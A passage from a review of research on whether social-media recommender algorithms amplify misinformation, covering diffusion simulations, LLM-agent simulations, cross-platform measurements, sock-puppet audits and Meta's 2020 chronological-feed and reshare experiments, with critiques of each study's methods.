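The node profile model is also doubtful because most of its spread on the health data must come from spontaneous sharers and the people they influenced, and would have happened whatever the recommender had listed. Apart from spontaneous sharing, the model only adds an obstacle to the linear threshold model, so with the same thresholds its spread should be lower. Instead, its spread was between 38.12% and 38.20% for four different recommenders, compared with less than 2% under the linear threshold model. The total also depends on how long the simulation runs, because spontaneous sharing continues in every round.

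The recommenders still rank in almost the same order in every model, but these problems make a figure such as 52% or 73% a poor estimate of how much of Twitter a false story would reach. The assumption that everybody shares a false story in their top ten recommendations also inflates the totals. If only one in 20 people did, the most-popular recommender would start with about 21 seeds per story on the PolitiFact data instead of 417.

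A more basic limitation is that the second experiment traced only fake articles. The independent cascade and linear threshold models do not use an article's content, so an accurate article with the same seeds would have spread just as far. The results show that popularity-based recommendation spreads each listed story widely. To show that it favours false stories, the researchers would have had to run the accurate articles through the same simulation and compare the results.

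Pathak's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Interventions Against Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks* (2025), introduces a diffusion model that includes features of the news and the users as well as the network. Such a model could at least represent differences in how true and false stories spread.

### Do superspreaders matter?

Pathak and colleagues also asked whether the result depends on people who share a lot of misinformation. They mainly defined a superspreader as someone whose shares were at least 60% fake, and their online appendix covers thresholds from 50% to 100%. The 60% threshold is low for the PolitiFact data, where 56% of all shares were of fake articles, and 636 of the 1,028 users met it. In the health data, only 92 of 5,406 users did.

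On the PolitiFact data, the most-popular recommender's lists contained more misinformation for people who were not superspreaders than for those who were, probably because superspreaders had already shared many of the popular false stories, as Eve had on the invented news site.

The researchers compared the groups' effect on spread using diffusion centrality, which is the expected spread from all the seeds minus the expected spread without that group. For example, if a story is expected to reach 50% of users from all its seeds and 30% without the superspreaders among them, the superspreaders' diffusion centrality is 20 percentage points.

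On the PolitiFact data, superspreaders had higher diffusion centrality than other users at every threshold up to 80%. At 90% and 100%, superspreaders became the minority, and the other users had more influence on spread. On the health data, where superspreaders were rare, the other users had more influence at every threshold. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the larger group has more influence. This is nearly inevitable, because removing a large group of seeds also removes many people whom the simulation had counted as reached. But on the health data, the other users still had more influence after the researchers divided each group's diffusion centrality by its size.

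For item-based recommendation on the PolitiFact data, the diffusion centrality of users who weren't superspreaders was not positive under the independent cascade model. Extra seeds can't reduce the spread in that model, so this result must come from chance variation between runs. Other small differences in the study could have the same cause.

The most-popular and trust-based recommenders produced the widest spread for every group the researchers examined. Removing superspreaders would therefore not eliminate the difference between recommenders.

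### When the simulation lets popularity build up

Pathak and colleagues made one set of recommendation lists and followed one spread from it, whereas Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, let each round of sharing change the next set of lists. Their simulation had 200 users: 180 regular users, 14 bots and 6 influencers. It began with 400 news items, 10% of them fake, and ran for 600 steps. Each user received ten recommendations per step. A user who engaged with a fake item counted as "infected" and could recover after 40 steps.

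| Recommender | Average infection rate | Misleading share of recommendations minus share of all content |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.476 | +0.058 |
| Random | 0.405 | +0.002 |
| User-based | 0.398 | +0.007 |
| Item-based | 0.267 | −0.018 |
| Content-based | 0.263 | −0.012 |

The most-popular recommender infected the most users, partly because the model assumes that new fake items are more engaging than new real ones. Every fake item started with an engagement score of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for real news. Engagement decays exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per step, so a popularity ranking places a fake item above brand-new real items for about four steps even if it attracts no further interest. The model also multiplies a user's tendency to share an item by its engagement score, so people were more likely to share a fake item even when it appeared in a random list.

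Jakobsen and colleagues defend the assumption with research on why people share fake news, and it may be realistic for some topics. But because the model gives fake items a head start, the simulation can't also be evidence that they gain an advantage. A run in which all items started at 1.0 would show how much of the difference between 0.476 and 0.405 comes from the ranking alone. The researchers set the proportions of bots, influencers and misinformation from their own impressions of social media because they found no published figures, and they ran the experiment only five times.

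Compared with random recommendation, item-based and content-based recommendation cut the infection rate by about 14 percentage points, while popularity-based recommendation raised it by 7. The item-based result conflicts with Pathak and colleagues' first experiment, where item-based lists were among the most misleading. In the simulation, each item has an artificial topic and users engage with topics they like, which may make an item's audience a better indicator of its content than it was in the PolitiFact data. Jakobsen and colleagues did not test a network-based recommender.

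A simulation with the opposite assumption produced a different result. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who reshared a message only if its quality, scored from −1 to +1, exceeded their personal minimum. It compared a chronological feed with a popularity ranking on four kinds of platform, each with ten runs of 10,000 steps. The table shows the average quality of the messages users saw, with widely seen messages counting for more.

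| Type of platform | Chronological feed | Popularity ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like (users reach each other through topic forums) | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook-like (friends, groups and pages) | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter-like (users follow each other) | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok-like (any message can reach anyone) | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Ranking by popularity slightly raised quality on the Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms. Users in this model preferred to reshare good messages, so engagement partly reflected quality, as in the model by Nematzadeh and colleagues.

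The TikTok-like platform behaved differently because all users shared a single pool of messages. Under the popularity ranking, only 0.2% of messages reached anyone, down from 16.9%, and nearly all of these dated from the first few steps. A typical message that reached anyone reached about 4,600 users, up from about 10. The average quality of these messages varied by chance, ranging from −0.243 in one run to +0.439 in another with identical settings.

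Saeed and colleagues measure how informative a message is, not whether it is true, and their TikTok-like platform lacks TikTok's personalisation. Their result still helps to interpret the earlier simulations by Pathak and colleagues and by Jakobsen and colleagues, whose most-popular recommenders also ranked one pool of items for everyone. That design is the most likely to turn an early lead into near-total reach, while feeds limited to followed accounts or groups seem to contain the effect. Whether the winning items are misleading depends on the simulated users' preferences, which are an assumption in these models.

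### Simulating X's formula

Li and Gao point out that Pathak and colleagues' study and others like it compare whole algorithms, so they can't show which part of an algorithm helps misleading content. In their own simulation, Li and Gao changed only the formula that combines predicted reactions into a score. They rebuilt the ranking from the code that X published in 2023, calibrated the spread to a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, and classified posts as low-credibility based on the sites they linked to.

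In those data, replies made up an average of 33.0% of the engagement with low-credibility posts, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility posts with the same total engagement. Low-credibility posts did not necessarily receive more engagement overall. Li and Gao argue that X's formula lets likes and reposts compensate for missing replies because it adds all the predicted reactions together. Under the 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, a post can offset a one-percentage-point lower chance of a reply with a 27-point higher chance of a like. The August 2026 weights reduce that to 10 points.

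Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to others, and sometimes increased it. Requiring a post to have enough predicted replies or quotes before it could benefit fully from likes did narrow the gap in exposure. The pattern held in 46 robustness checks.

Li and Gao's data and code make their simulation closer to a real platform than the others. But the advantage they describe is relative to a rule that requires replies, so it doesn't show that X's formula gives low-credibility posts more exposure than a chronological feed would. The formula's high weight on replies should disadvantage posts that get few of them. The argument also assumes that replies are more thoughtful than likes, but many replies are insults.

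### Language models as simulated users

Most of these simulations represent each user with a few numbers and a rule. Some newer ones use language models instead, each given a description of a person to imitate. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such personas capture the psychological and social causes of misinformation more realistically. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such simulation, whose agents had different ages, genders and personalities. In it, labelling news with accuracy scores and blocking particular influencers reduced the spread of misinformation, especially in networks where a few accounts have most of the connections. Encouraging agents to comment made no significant difference.

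Work that combines language-model agents with recommenders has concentrated on outcomes other than the spread of misleading content. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reviews simulations that deal mainly with opinions, polarisation and bias in recommendations. In one of them, Unicoon, content travels through both users' connections and a recommender, as in Pathak and colleagues' design, but the connections also change as the agents interact.

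Comparing rankings with these LLM agents requires caution. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), agents engaged with news more than four times as often when it was moved up the feed as they did under two alternative interventions. People also engage more with posts near the top, because they scroll. A language model instead receives the whole feed as one long text, and its responses can depend on where something appears in that text. Part of a popularity ranking's apparent effect could therefore come from the model's sensitivity to position in its input.

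The limit researchers set on agents' actions can also determine whether ranking seems to matter. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), agents could at first take up to 12 actions per round, and different timeline algorithms produced no meaningful difference in activity. When the limit was 20, agents averaged 16.91 actions with the TwHIN recommender and 15.60 with a chronological timeline. The limit of 12 had hidden this difference because agents would have exceeded it with either feed.

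## How much reach do live platforms give misleading posts?

On most large platforms in Europe, accounts that repeatedly post false claims get several times as many reactions per follower as reliable accounts do. Nobody has shown how much of this gap comes from ranking by popularity or by social ties, because outside observers can usually see how far a post spread but not which part of the platform spread it.

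Researchers have three main ways to observe a running platform without changing its ranking:

- They can compare a post's views (also called impressions) or reactions with its author's follower count. This can cover millions of public posts. But a view count doesn't separate the author's followers from people who got the post through a repost, a search or a recommendation.
- They can run automated test accounts, often called sock puppets, and record what the platform recommends to them. The researchers know everything each account has done and can vary one thing at a time, but the accounts only imitate people.
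- They can ask users to donate data, for example by letting researchers record what appears in their feeds. This shows what real people see, usually for a few hundred volunteers at a time.

### Misleading content on six platforms

The broadest recent measurement is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). Fact-checkers and researchers in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain collected 3.3 million posts, mostly from October 2025, about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. LinkedIn supplied a random sample. On the other platforms, the researchers searched for about 100 keywords per language.

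They then drew 500 relevant posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000, so the results approximate what people saw, not just what they posted. Fact-checkers labelled every post. A second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of them and agreed with the first 85% of the time.

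The same project also compared accounts, classing them as low-credibility if they had shared at least two misleading posts and high-credibility if at least 95% of their posts were trustworthy. The rest, often accounts that post opinion, were classed as "neither". The last four columns of the table cover these accounts, and the ratios are calculated from the averages shown.

| Platform | Misleading share of sampled posts (95% interval) | Interactions per post per 1,000 followers, high-credibility | Low-credibility | Neither | Low ÷ high |
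|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 12.7 | 27 | 38.2 | 2.1 |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 0.62 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 0.7 | 8 | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 1.26 | 11.9 | 18.1 | 9.4 |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 4.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 3.1 |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 1.4 |

TikTok's 25% is a share of posts about five contested subjects, so it leaves out entertainment and sport. It also leaves out "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without making a false claim. Including them raises the figure to 40.5%. The choice of keywords probably pushes the shares up. Half the keywords were ambiguous or typical of false claims, and the fact-checkers dropped any of these that returned no viral misinformation in the first 20 results.

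Other ways of counting give very different numbers. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found links to low-credibility sites in only 0.08% of posts, and ten accounts had posted 62% of those links. But the study used all posts as its denominator, did not account for views and could not detect false claims made without a link, so the 300-fold gap between its figure and TikTok's is not a reliable measure of how the two platforms differ.

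In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested how much keyword choice affected the results of the project's first round, in spring 2025, by repeatedly resampling the keywords and recalculating the results. TikTok's misleading share in that round was 20.1%, with an interval of 17.9% to 22.6% from sampling alone. Allowing for keyword choice and labelling errors widened the interval to 14.8% to 26.9%.

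Between the two rounds, the misleading share rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, but changed little elsewhere. Both rounds used the same search framework, so keyword choice matters less for this comparison. However, TikTok and YouTube were the only two platforms that gave the researchers access to their data interfaces in time for the second round, so part of the increase could come from better data.

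These shares alone don't show amplification. If a quarter of the TikTok videos on these subjects were misleading and the ranking treated all videos alike, the misleading ones would still get a quarter of the views.

### Reactions compared with followers

The ratio in the last column of the table is closer to a measure of amplification. Science Feedback calls it the "misinformation premium" and interprets it as an indicator of algorithmic amplification. Its own ratios for Facebook and Instagram, 9 and 4, are somewhat higher than the averages imply. TikTok has the highest share of misleading posts but one of the lowest premiums, so the two measures capture different things.

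The accounts in the "neither" column, which mostly post opinion, make the premium harder to interpret. On X, TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn, they got more interactions per follower than the low-credibility accounts, which should not happen if falsehood earned the extra reactions. On these four platforms, the premium may largely reflect how few reactions news organisations get for their size. The Facebook and YouTube results fit better with a specific advantage for low-credibility accounts.

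Account size also explains part of the gap. Smaller accounts tend to get more interactions per follower, and low-credibility accounts on X averaged about 115,000 followers, compared with 1,029,000 for high-credibility ones. Science Feedback therefore also compared accounts within four size groups. On YouTube, the ratio fell from 11 overall to between 2.4 and 6.6 within the groups. TikTok had no significant gap in the three groups of smaller accounts. On X, the gap remained in every group, and the ratio grew with account size, from about 3 among the smallest accounts to 28 among the largest. On LinkedIn, high-credibility accounts got more than twice as many interactions per follower as low-credibility ones in both of its size groups.

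The way the study selected accounts may have inflated the premium. One of its two lists contained the 50 accounts with the most total views for each platform and language. An account with few followers can make that list only if its posts get unusually many views for its size, and the low-credibility accounts had fewer followers. The second list, which fact-checkers compiled from experience, gave similar results, but fact-checkers are also most likely to notice accounts whose posts spread widely. Low-credibility accounts aren't always smaller. *Easy-access online social media metrics are associated with misinformation sharing activity* (2024) found that X users who shared less factual material had more followers on average.

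View counts were available for three platforms. Low-credibility accounts got about five times as many views per follower on X and YouTube and twice as many on TikTok. These gaps were smaller than the gaps in interactions on X and YouTube and equal to the gap on TikTok. On X, the gap in interactions was roughly tenfold, which suggests that each view of a low-credibility account's post produced about twice as many reactions.

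Popularity ranking would favour misleading items only if they drew more reactions per view than other items, and the X figures give some support for that assumption. The support is indirect because the figures cover everything these accounts posted, true or false. X also shows posts to people it predicts will react, so reactions per view depend partly on how well it chose the viewers.

The premium on X rose from about 4 in spring 2025 to about 10 in the second round. But among accounts that the researchers tracked through both periods, the change in engagement per follower did not differ between low- and high-credibility accounts. The researchers drew up a new list of most-viewed accounts for the second round, so the rise may come more from new accounts on that list than from a change in how X treats low-credibility accounts. Low-credibility accounts gained followers faster than high-credibility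 ones on X (1.4% a month against 0.4%) but more slowly on TikTok (1.6% against 4.3%). The other four platforms showed no significant difference.

These measurements show only the extra reach from the platform as a whole, including its users. None of them separates the effect of popularity signals from that of social ties.

### A fivefold gap without any ranking

A gap in views as large as the one on X can arise on a platform that doesn't rank posts. Suppose a site shows everyone a chronological feed of posts and reposts from the accounts they follow. A newspaper and a small account that specialises in rumours each publish one post.

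| | Newspaper | Rumour account |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Followers who open the site that day | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that each of them sees the post | 10% | 15% |
| Views by followers | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Viewers who repost it | 0.1% | 1% |
| Further views from each repost | 40 | 40 |
| Total views | 20,833 | 10,000 |
| Total views per 1,000 followers | 20.8 | 100 |

The newspaper has gathered followers over fifteen years, and many of them no longer use the site. The rumour account is newer and posts in the evening, when its followers are online, while the newspaper posts around the clock. The rumour account also writes in a style that encourages sharing. Each view of its post leads to an average of 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 further views, each of those leads to another 0.4, and so on, so 6,000 initial views become 6,000 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 10,000 in total.

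The rumour account gets 4.8 times as many views per follower as the newspaper. More active followers account for a factor of 2, timing for 1.5 and reposts for 1.6. If its viewers were also twice as likely to react, it would get 9.6 times as many interactions per follower, close to the ratio on X. Comparing it with a newspaper that has the same number of followers would not remove the gap if those followers were as inactive as the larger newspaper's.

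Reposts travel along social ties, so a third of the advantage in this example is a network effect, but no recommender selected the post for anyone. The example would also work if the rumour were true. An honest columnist with a young audience and a provocative style would get the same advantage, which also fits the high figures for accounts in the "neither" category.

### Corsi's study of Twitter impressions

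Twitter began providing impression counts through its data interface in January 2023. Corsi (2023), in *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, used them to study about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks of that month. About 88,000 linked to sites with low credibility ratings and 188,000 to sites with high ratings.

Corsi divided the tweets on each topic into 16 combinations of four engagement levels and four levels of author follower count. The study then compared low- and high-credibility tweets within each combination, using 1,000 random resamples. On average, low-credibility tweets about COVID-19 had 19.2% more impressions than high-credibility ones, and those about climate change had 95.8% more. Low-credibility tweets had more impressions in 84.4% of the COVID-19 resamples and 97.9% of the climate change resamples.

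Almost all of the difference came from tweets in the top group for both engagement and followers, where the gaps were 30% and 129%. The matching is weakest in this group because the top quarter has no upper limit, so it can include an account just above the cutoff and another with a hundred times as many followers. If the low-credibility tweets in the group came from larger accounts or had more engagement, they would get more impressions even under a neutral ranking. The most-viewed low-credibility tweet in the group linked to a *Daily Mail* story about an army unit that monitored critics of lockdown. The tweet was classed as low-credibility because of the site's rating, whether or not the story was accurate.

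Because Corsi compared tweets with similar engagement, the method would mostly miss any extra reach that low-credibility tweets gained from popularity signals such as likes. Matching on followers removes one explanation based on social ties but leaves others, such as reposts by well-connected users. The remaining difference can therefore be attributed only to Twitter as a whole.

Corsi's result also seems to conflict with the newer figures for X. If low-credibility tweets get more impressions for the same engagement, they get fewer reactions per view, but Science Feedback's data suggest they get more. The results may differ because the studies were done years apart, because the groups are broad, or because one study compared links and the other compared accounts.

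### What test accounts get

Test accounts record what the platform shows a known user, so differences in followers and posting styles don't affect the results. Much of the early work on misinformation used YouTube. In audits published in 2021 and 2023, Tomlein, Srba and colleagues had automated accounts watch videos promoting conspiracy theories and then videos debunking them. On some topics, watching the conspiracy videos led to more misleading recommendations, and watching the debunking videos could reverse the effect.

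In a newer study also co-authored by Srba, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-four took a side on the flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics, and the other four engaged with both sides of US politics. Each account spent a day searching for and watching matching videos, then 9 or 15 days on the "For You" page. A language model used each video's description and transcript to decide whether the account should watch, like and bookmark it or skip it. Most accounts also showed an interest in cooking, a neutral topic for comparison.

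TikTok personalised its recommendations much more strongly for cooking than for contested topics, except US politics. Pecher and colleagues call this a "neutralising effect" and found it strong for misinformation-themed topics. The contested videos that TikTok recommended tended to agree with the account's stance. An account that opposed vaccines would therefore tend to get relatively few videos about vaccines, but many of those would oppose them too.

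This result shows how TikTok responded to an account's own watching and liking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of popularity or social ties. Pecher and colleagues note earlier audits in which recommenders moved users towards mainstream content that was often more popular. If that happened here, popularity reduced exposure to misleading content, as it did for Eve on the invented news site.

Other audits vary how users word their searches or what they read on other websites. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) tested TikTok's search function with questions about breast cancer. The wording of the question was strongly associated with how much misinformation the search returned, and even plainly medical questions returned some. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) sends test accounts to read 20 articles on other websites before they return to YouTube's homepage.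 This design can show whether browsing elsewhere affects recommendations, which follower and view counts would not reveal.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audit results were hard to reproduce and stayed valid for only a short time. Audits of this kind also use accounts that behave artificially, and platforms try to block them. The audit in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) had to stop after 11 November 2024 because TikTok had stepped up its bot detection. It measured partisanship and left misinformation to future work.

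Reddit's r/popular page is a trending feed available to everyone, so researchers can study it without test accounts. It is one of the closest live equivalents of a popularity-based recommender, and would be a good place to test whether popularity favours misleading posts. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) tracked the page for 11 months, but concentrated on what makes posts popular and how popularity affects engagement.

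### Feeds from real users

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues analysed the feeds of 806 US Twitter users from February 2023. The data include each user's ranked and chronological feeds from the same moment, so comparing the two largely controls for differences in followers and timing. The main analysis used 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants with similar backgrounds.

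The ranked feed concentrated attention on fewer accounts, showing these participants posts from 11,800 accounts, compared with 22,900 in the chronological feed. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 of the 376 participants and in the chronological feeds of 94. The ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feed included the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and Fox News. None of these six was in the top ten of the ranked feed.

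Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility in the ranked feed, but this advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for other characteristics. Accounts gained visibility if they posted agitating content or if Musk replied to or retweeted them, and lost it if they had the old form of verification, which Twitter had given to businesses, officials and other prominent users.

Of the studies that observe live platforms, this one comes closest to identifying a social signal: attention from Musk, whose account is the most central in the network. The finding is still a correlation, since Musk may have replied to posts that were already doing well. The study measured political leaning and tone but did not check whether posts were misleading.

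In Corsi's study, low-credibility tweets had an especially large lead over high-credibility ones among verified accounts. If the ranking moved down established news organisations with the old verification badge, low-credibility accounts with the same badge would look amplified by comparison, even if they gained no reach themselves.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that X's ranked feed contained less news than its chronological feed, but from slightly more reliable sources. The study observed 243 X users for a week, then had them use each feed for a week. This result and Corsi's can both be true, because Corsi compared impressions per tweet, and a few low-credibility tweets can get unusually many views even if a typical user's feed contains slightly more reliable news.

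### Data access under EU law

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to better data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers publicly available data, and Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study risks such as harm to elections or public health.

Science Feedback used Article 40(12) to ask all six platforms for random samples of 200,000 posts per language, but only LinkedIn provided one. TikTok and YouTube allowed keyword searches through their data interfaces, which cannot produce a random sample. X refused in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements, and by February 2026 it had not answered an appeal or a second application. In January 2026 the group also sent six requests for non-public data on what accounts earn from their posts, and it had received no reply when it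 published its report.

Even complete answers to those requests would not have explained the gaps in reach. Researchers would also need to know whether each view came through a followed account, a repost or a recommendation, and which signals led the system to show the post. Bekavac and Mayer argue that outside measurements can show how a system behaves but not why, and that vetted access may extend to the recommender's code. The code alone would show which signals the system uses, but not how many views of misleading posts each signal produced.

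## What changes when a platform's ranking is switched in an experiment?

An experiment can separate the effect of a ranking from the effect of an author's followers by randomly assigning users to rankings. Suppose the invented site with the newspaper and the rumour account moved a random half of its users from the chronological feed to a ranked one. Both halves would have about the same mix of active users, evening readers and rumour followers. If one half then saw clearly more of the rumour account, the ranking would be the reason.

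Two large random groups differ only slightly by chance. Suppose misleading posts make up 3% of the average feed, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between users. With 10,000 users in each group, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.07 percentage points by chance. A ranking that raised the share from 3% to 4% would therefore be easy to detect.

Switching a live feed's ranking replaces every part of it at once, including predicted reactions, social ties and any penalties for unreliable sources, so the experiment measures the net effect of all these changes.

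### What stays the same when only a few users switch

An experiment on a sample of users also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. Take a false post with 10,000 likes on Facebook, which had about 231 million adult US accounts in 2020. If 23,000 of those users switched to a chronological feed and became half as likely to like the post, it would lose about half a like. Its likes would still bring it the same exposure among everyone else. If all users switched, the post would lose 5,000 likes at first, and then any further likes that those 5,000 would have led to. Such an experiment therefore captures almost none of the feedback that lets an early lead lock in. The switched users also still receive posts that their friends found in ranked feeds and reshared.

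Ranking may also change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranked feeds reward some messages, so people who post learn which ones spread. Suppose a page's owner learns that rumours reach more people and goes from posting one rumour in ten posts to three in ten. Followers with a chronological feed see the extra rumours too, so comparing them with followers who have a ranked feed doesn't measure this increase.

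These omissions can bias the result in either direction. If a ranking limits the reach of unreliable sources, switching it off for everyone could increase that reach by more than a small experiment suggests.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiments of this kind took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta worked with outside academics to change consenting users' feeds for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a randomly chosen group got a chronological feed and the others kept their usual ranked one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

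People with chronological feeds saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, the opposite of what we would expect if ranking by engagement favoured misleading posts. On Facebook, the share of content from these sources was about 69% higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked feed. The study counted everything from a source as untrustworthy once the source had two or more reports against it, and did not check individual posts.

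The chronological feeds also made people spend much less time on the platforms, so they may not have seen more untrustworthy posts in total, even though such posts made up a larger share of their feeds. If someone with a chronological Facebook feed viewed 41% fewer posts than before, they would have seen the same number of untrustworthy ones.

One possible reason for the larger share is that a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. A user might have 40 friends who each post once a day and follow two pages that each post 20 times a day, one of them untrustworthy. The untrustworthy page then supplies a quarter of the chronological feed. If a ranked feed gives the two pages only a fifth of the places, split equally, because the user reacts more to friends, the untrustworthy page's share falls to 10%.

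Facebook also ranked posts lower if they came from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged. The chronological feed removed that penalty along with the predictions of engagement. The share of content from untrustworthy sources in the ranked feed was 0.59 times the share in the chronological feed. Roughly that ratio could result if engagement predictions multiplied the share by 1.5 and penalties multiplied it by 0.4, or if engagement predictions had no effect and penalties accounted for the whole reduction. The experiment is good evidence that Facebook's feed as a whole reduced exposure to these sources at the time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of popularity or predicted engagement.

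Switching Facebook's feed to chronological order reduced uncivil content but also made the feed less trustworthy. An experiment that measures hostility therefore can't replace one that measures misleading content.

The larger share of untrustworthy content had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Moody College's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* also reports that none of the project's first changes to the feeds swayed participants' political beliefs.

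### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Meta altered its ranking while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. These changed the ranked feed used as the comparison, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking reduces misinformation, when the experiment partly tested an emergency version.

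Bagchi and colleagues estimated the size of the problem from a separate Meta dataset of news-link views. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to classify more than a thousand sources. The untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months, and NewsGuard's ratings gave similar results. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so other changes in the news could have contributed, such as people reading more from established outlets while officials were counting votes. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden part of the drop.

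The 24% figure is too small to explain the whole gap between the feeds. Even if the emergency changes had cut the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the share without them would still have been 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591/0.76 = 0.78). But the drop began on 3 November, so it overlapped with only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Adjusted for that overlap, the ranked feed's share without the changes would have been about 32% lower than the chronological feed's. To account for the whole gap, the changes would have had to cut the share by 73% while they were in force. This calculation is rough because it applies a figure for news links to a measure that covered all posts, but it suggests that the criticism weakens the surprising result without reversing it.

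Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that Guess and colleagues had written that a different ranking system might have given different results. The two groups mainly disagree about whether that general caution was enough. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics, told UCD that the paper makes Facebook's standard algorithm look good at stopping misinformation, "which is questionable".

Meta's involvement made the omission more awkward. Courthouse News reports that the company funded the study and supplied 12 co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, Meta was also closely involved in choosing the research questions and methods. The academics registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't have to announce ranking changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows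 researchers are studying its algorithm could therefore improve it during the study.

### Feeds without reshares

Another of the 2020 experiments comes closer to testing social ties. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a random group of Facebook users got feeds without reshared posts for three months. They saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news by the end. The study found no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

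Removing the ranking increased exposure to untrustworthy sources, while removing reshares, which travel along social ties, reduced it. That reduction fits the idea that networks carry misleading content further. But reshares had also been bringing people other political news, and the fall in news knowledge suggests that some of it was useful. To show that resharing favours untrustworthy sources, removing reshares would have to lower the proportion of political news that came from those sources, not just the amount. The experiment also removed reshares only from the participants' feeds. Other users went on resharing, so posts could still become popular that way before they reached the participants from their original sources.

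In a third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced how much content users saw from sources on their own political side. Exposure to these sources fell to 36.2% in the treatment group and stayed at 53.7% in the control group. This reduction of about a third did not make people measurably less polarised. The result is evidence about homophily and attitudes, but it provides little evidence on whether like-minded neighbourhoods spread falsehoods.

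### What Twitter's ranking added to the accounts people followed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two feeds for each participant at the same moment. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated these roughly 20 tweets in random order, without first seeing the ranked feed on their own screens.

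The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets in the chronological feed varied.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
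| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The most informative result is in the last row. Twitter's ranking kept users on the site for longer, but they said they wanted the political tweets it selected less than the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Engagement is therefore a poor guide to what people value, at least in politics. GPT-4's separate labels for the tweets gave similar results for anger, political leaning and hostility.

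Milli and colleagues did not measure whether the tweets were true or their sources credible, and a tweet's anger does not show whether it is accurate. The feelings in the table are immediate reactions to single tweets and may not have lasted. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, related the ranking of posts in 715 US users' feeds to the human values the posts expressed, which is also a separate matter from whether the posts were false.

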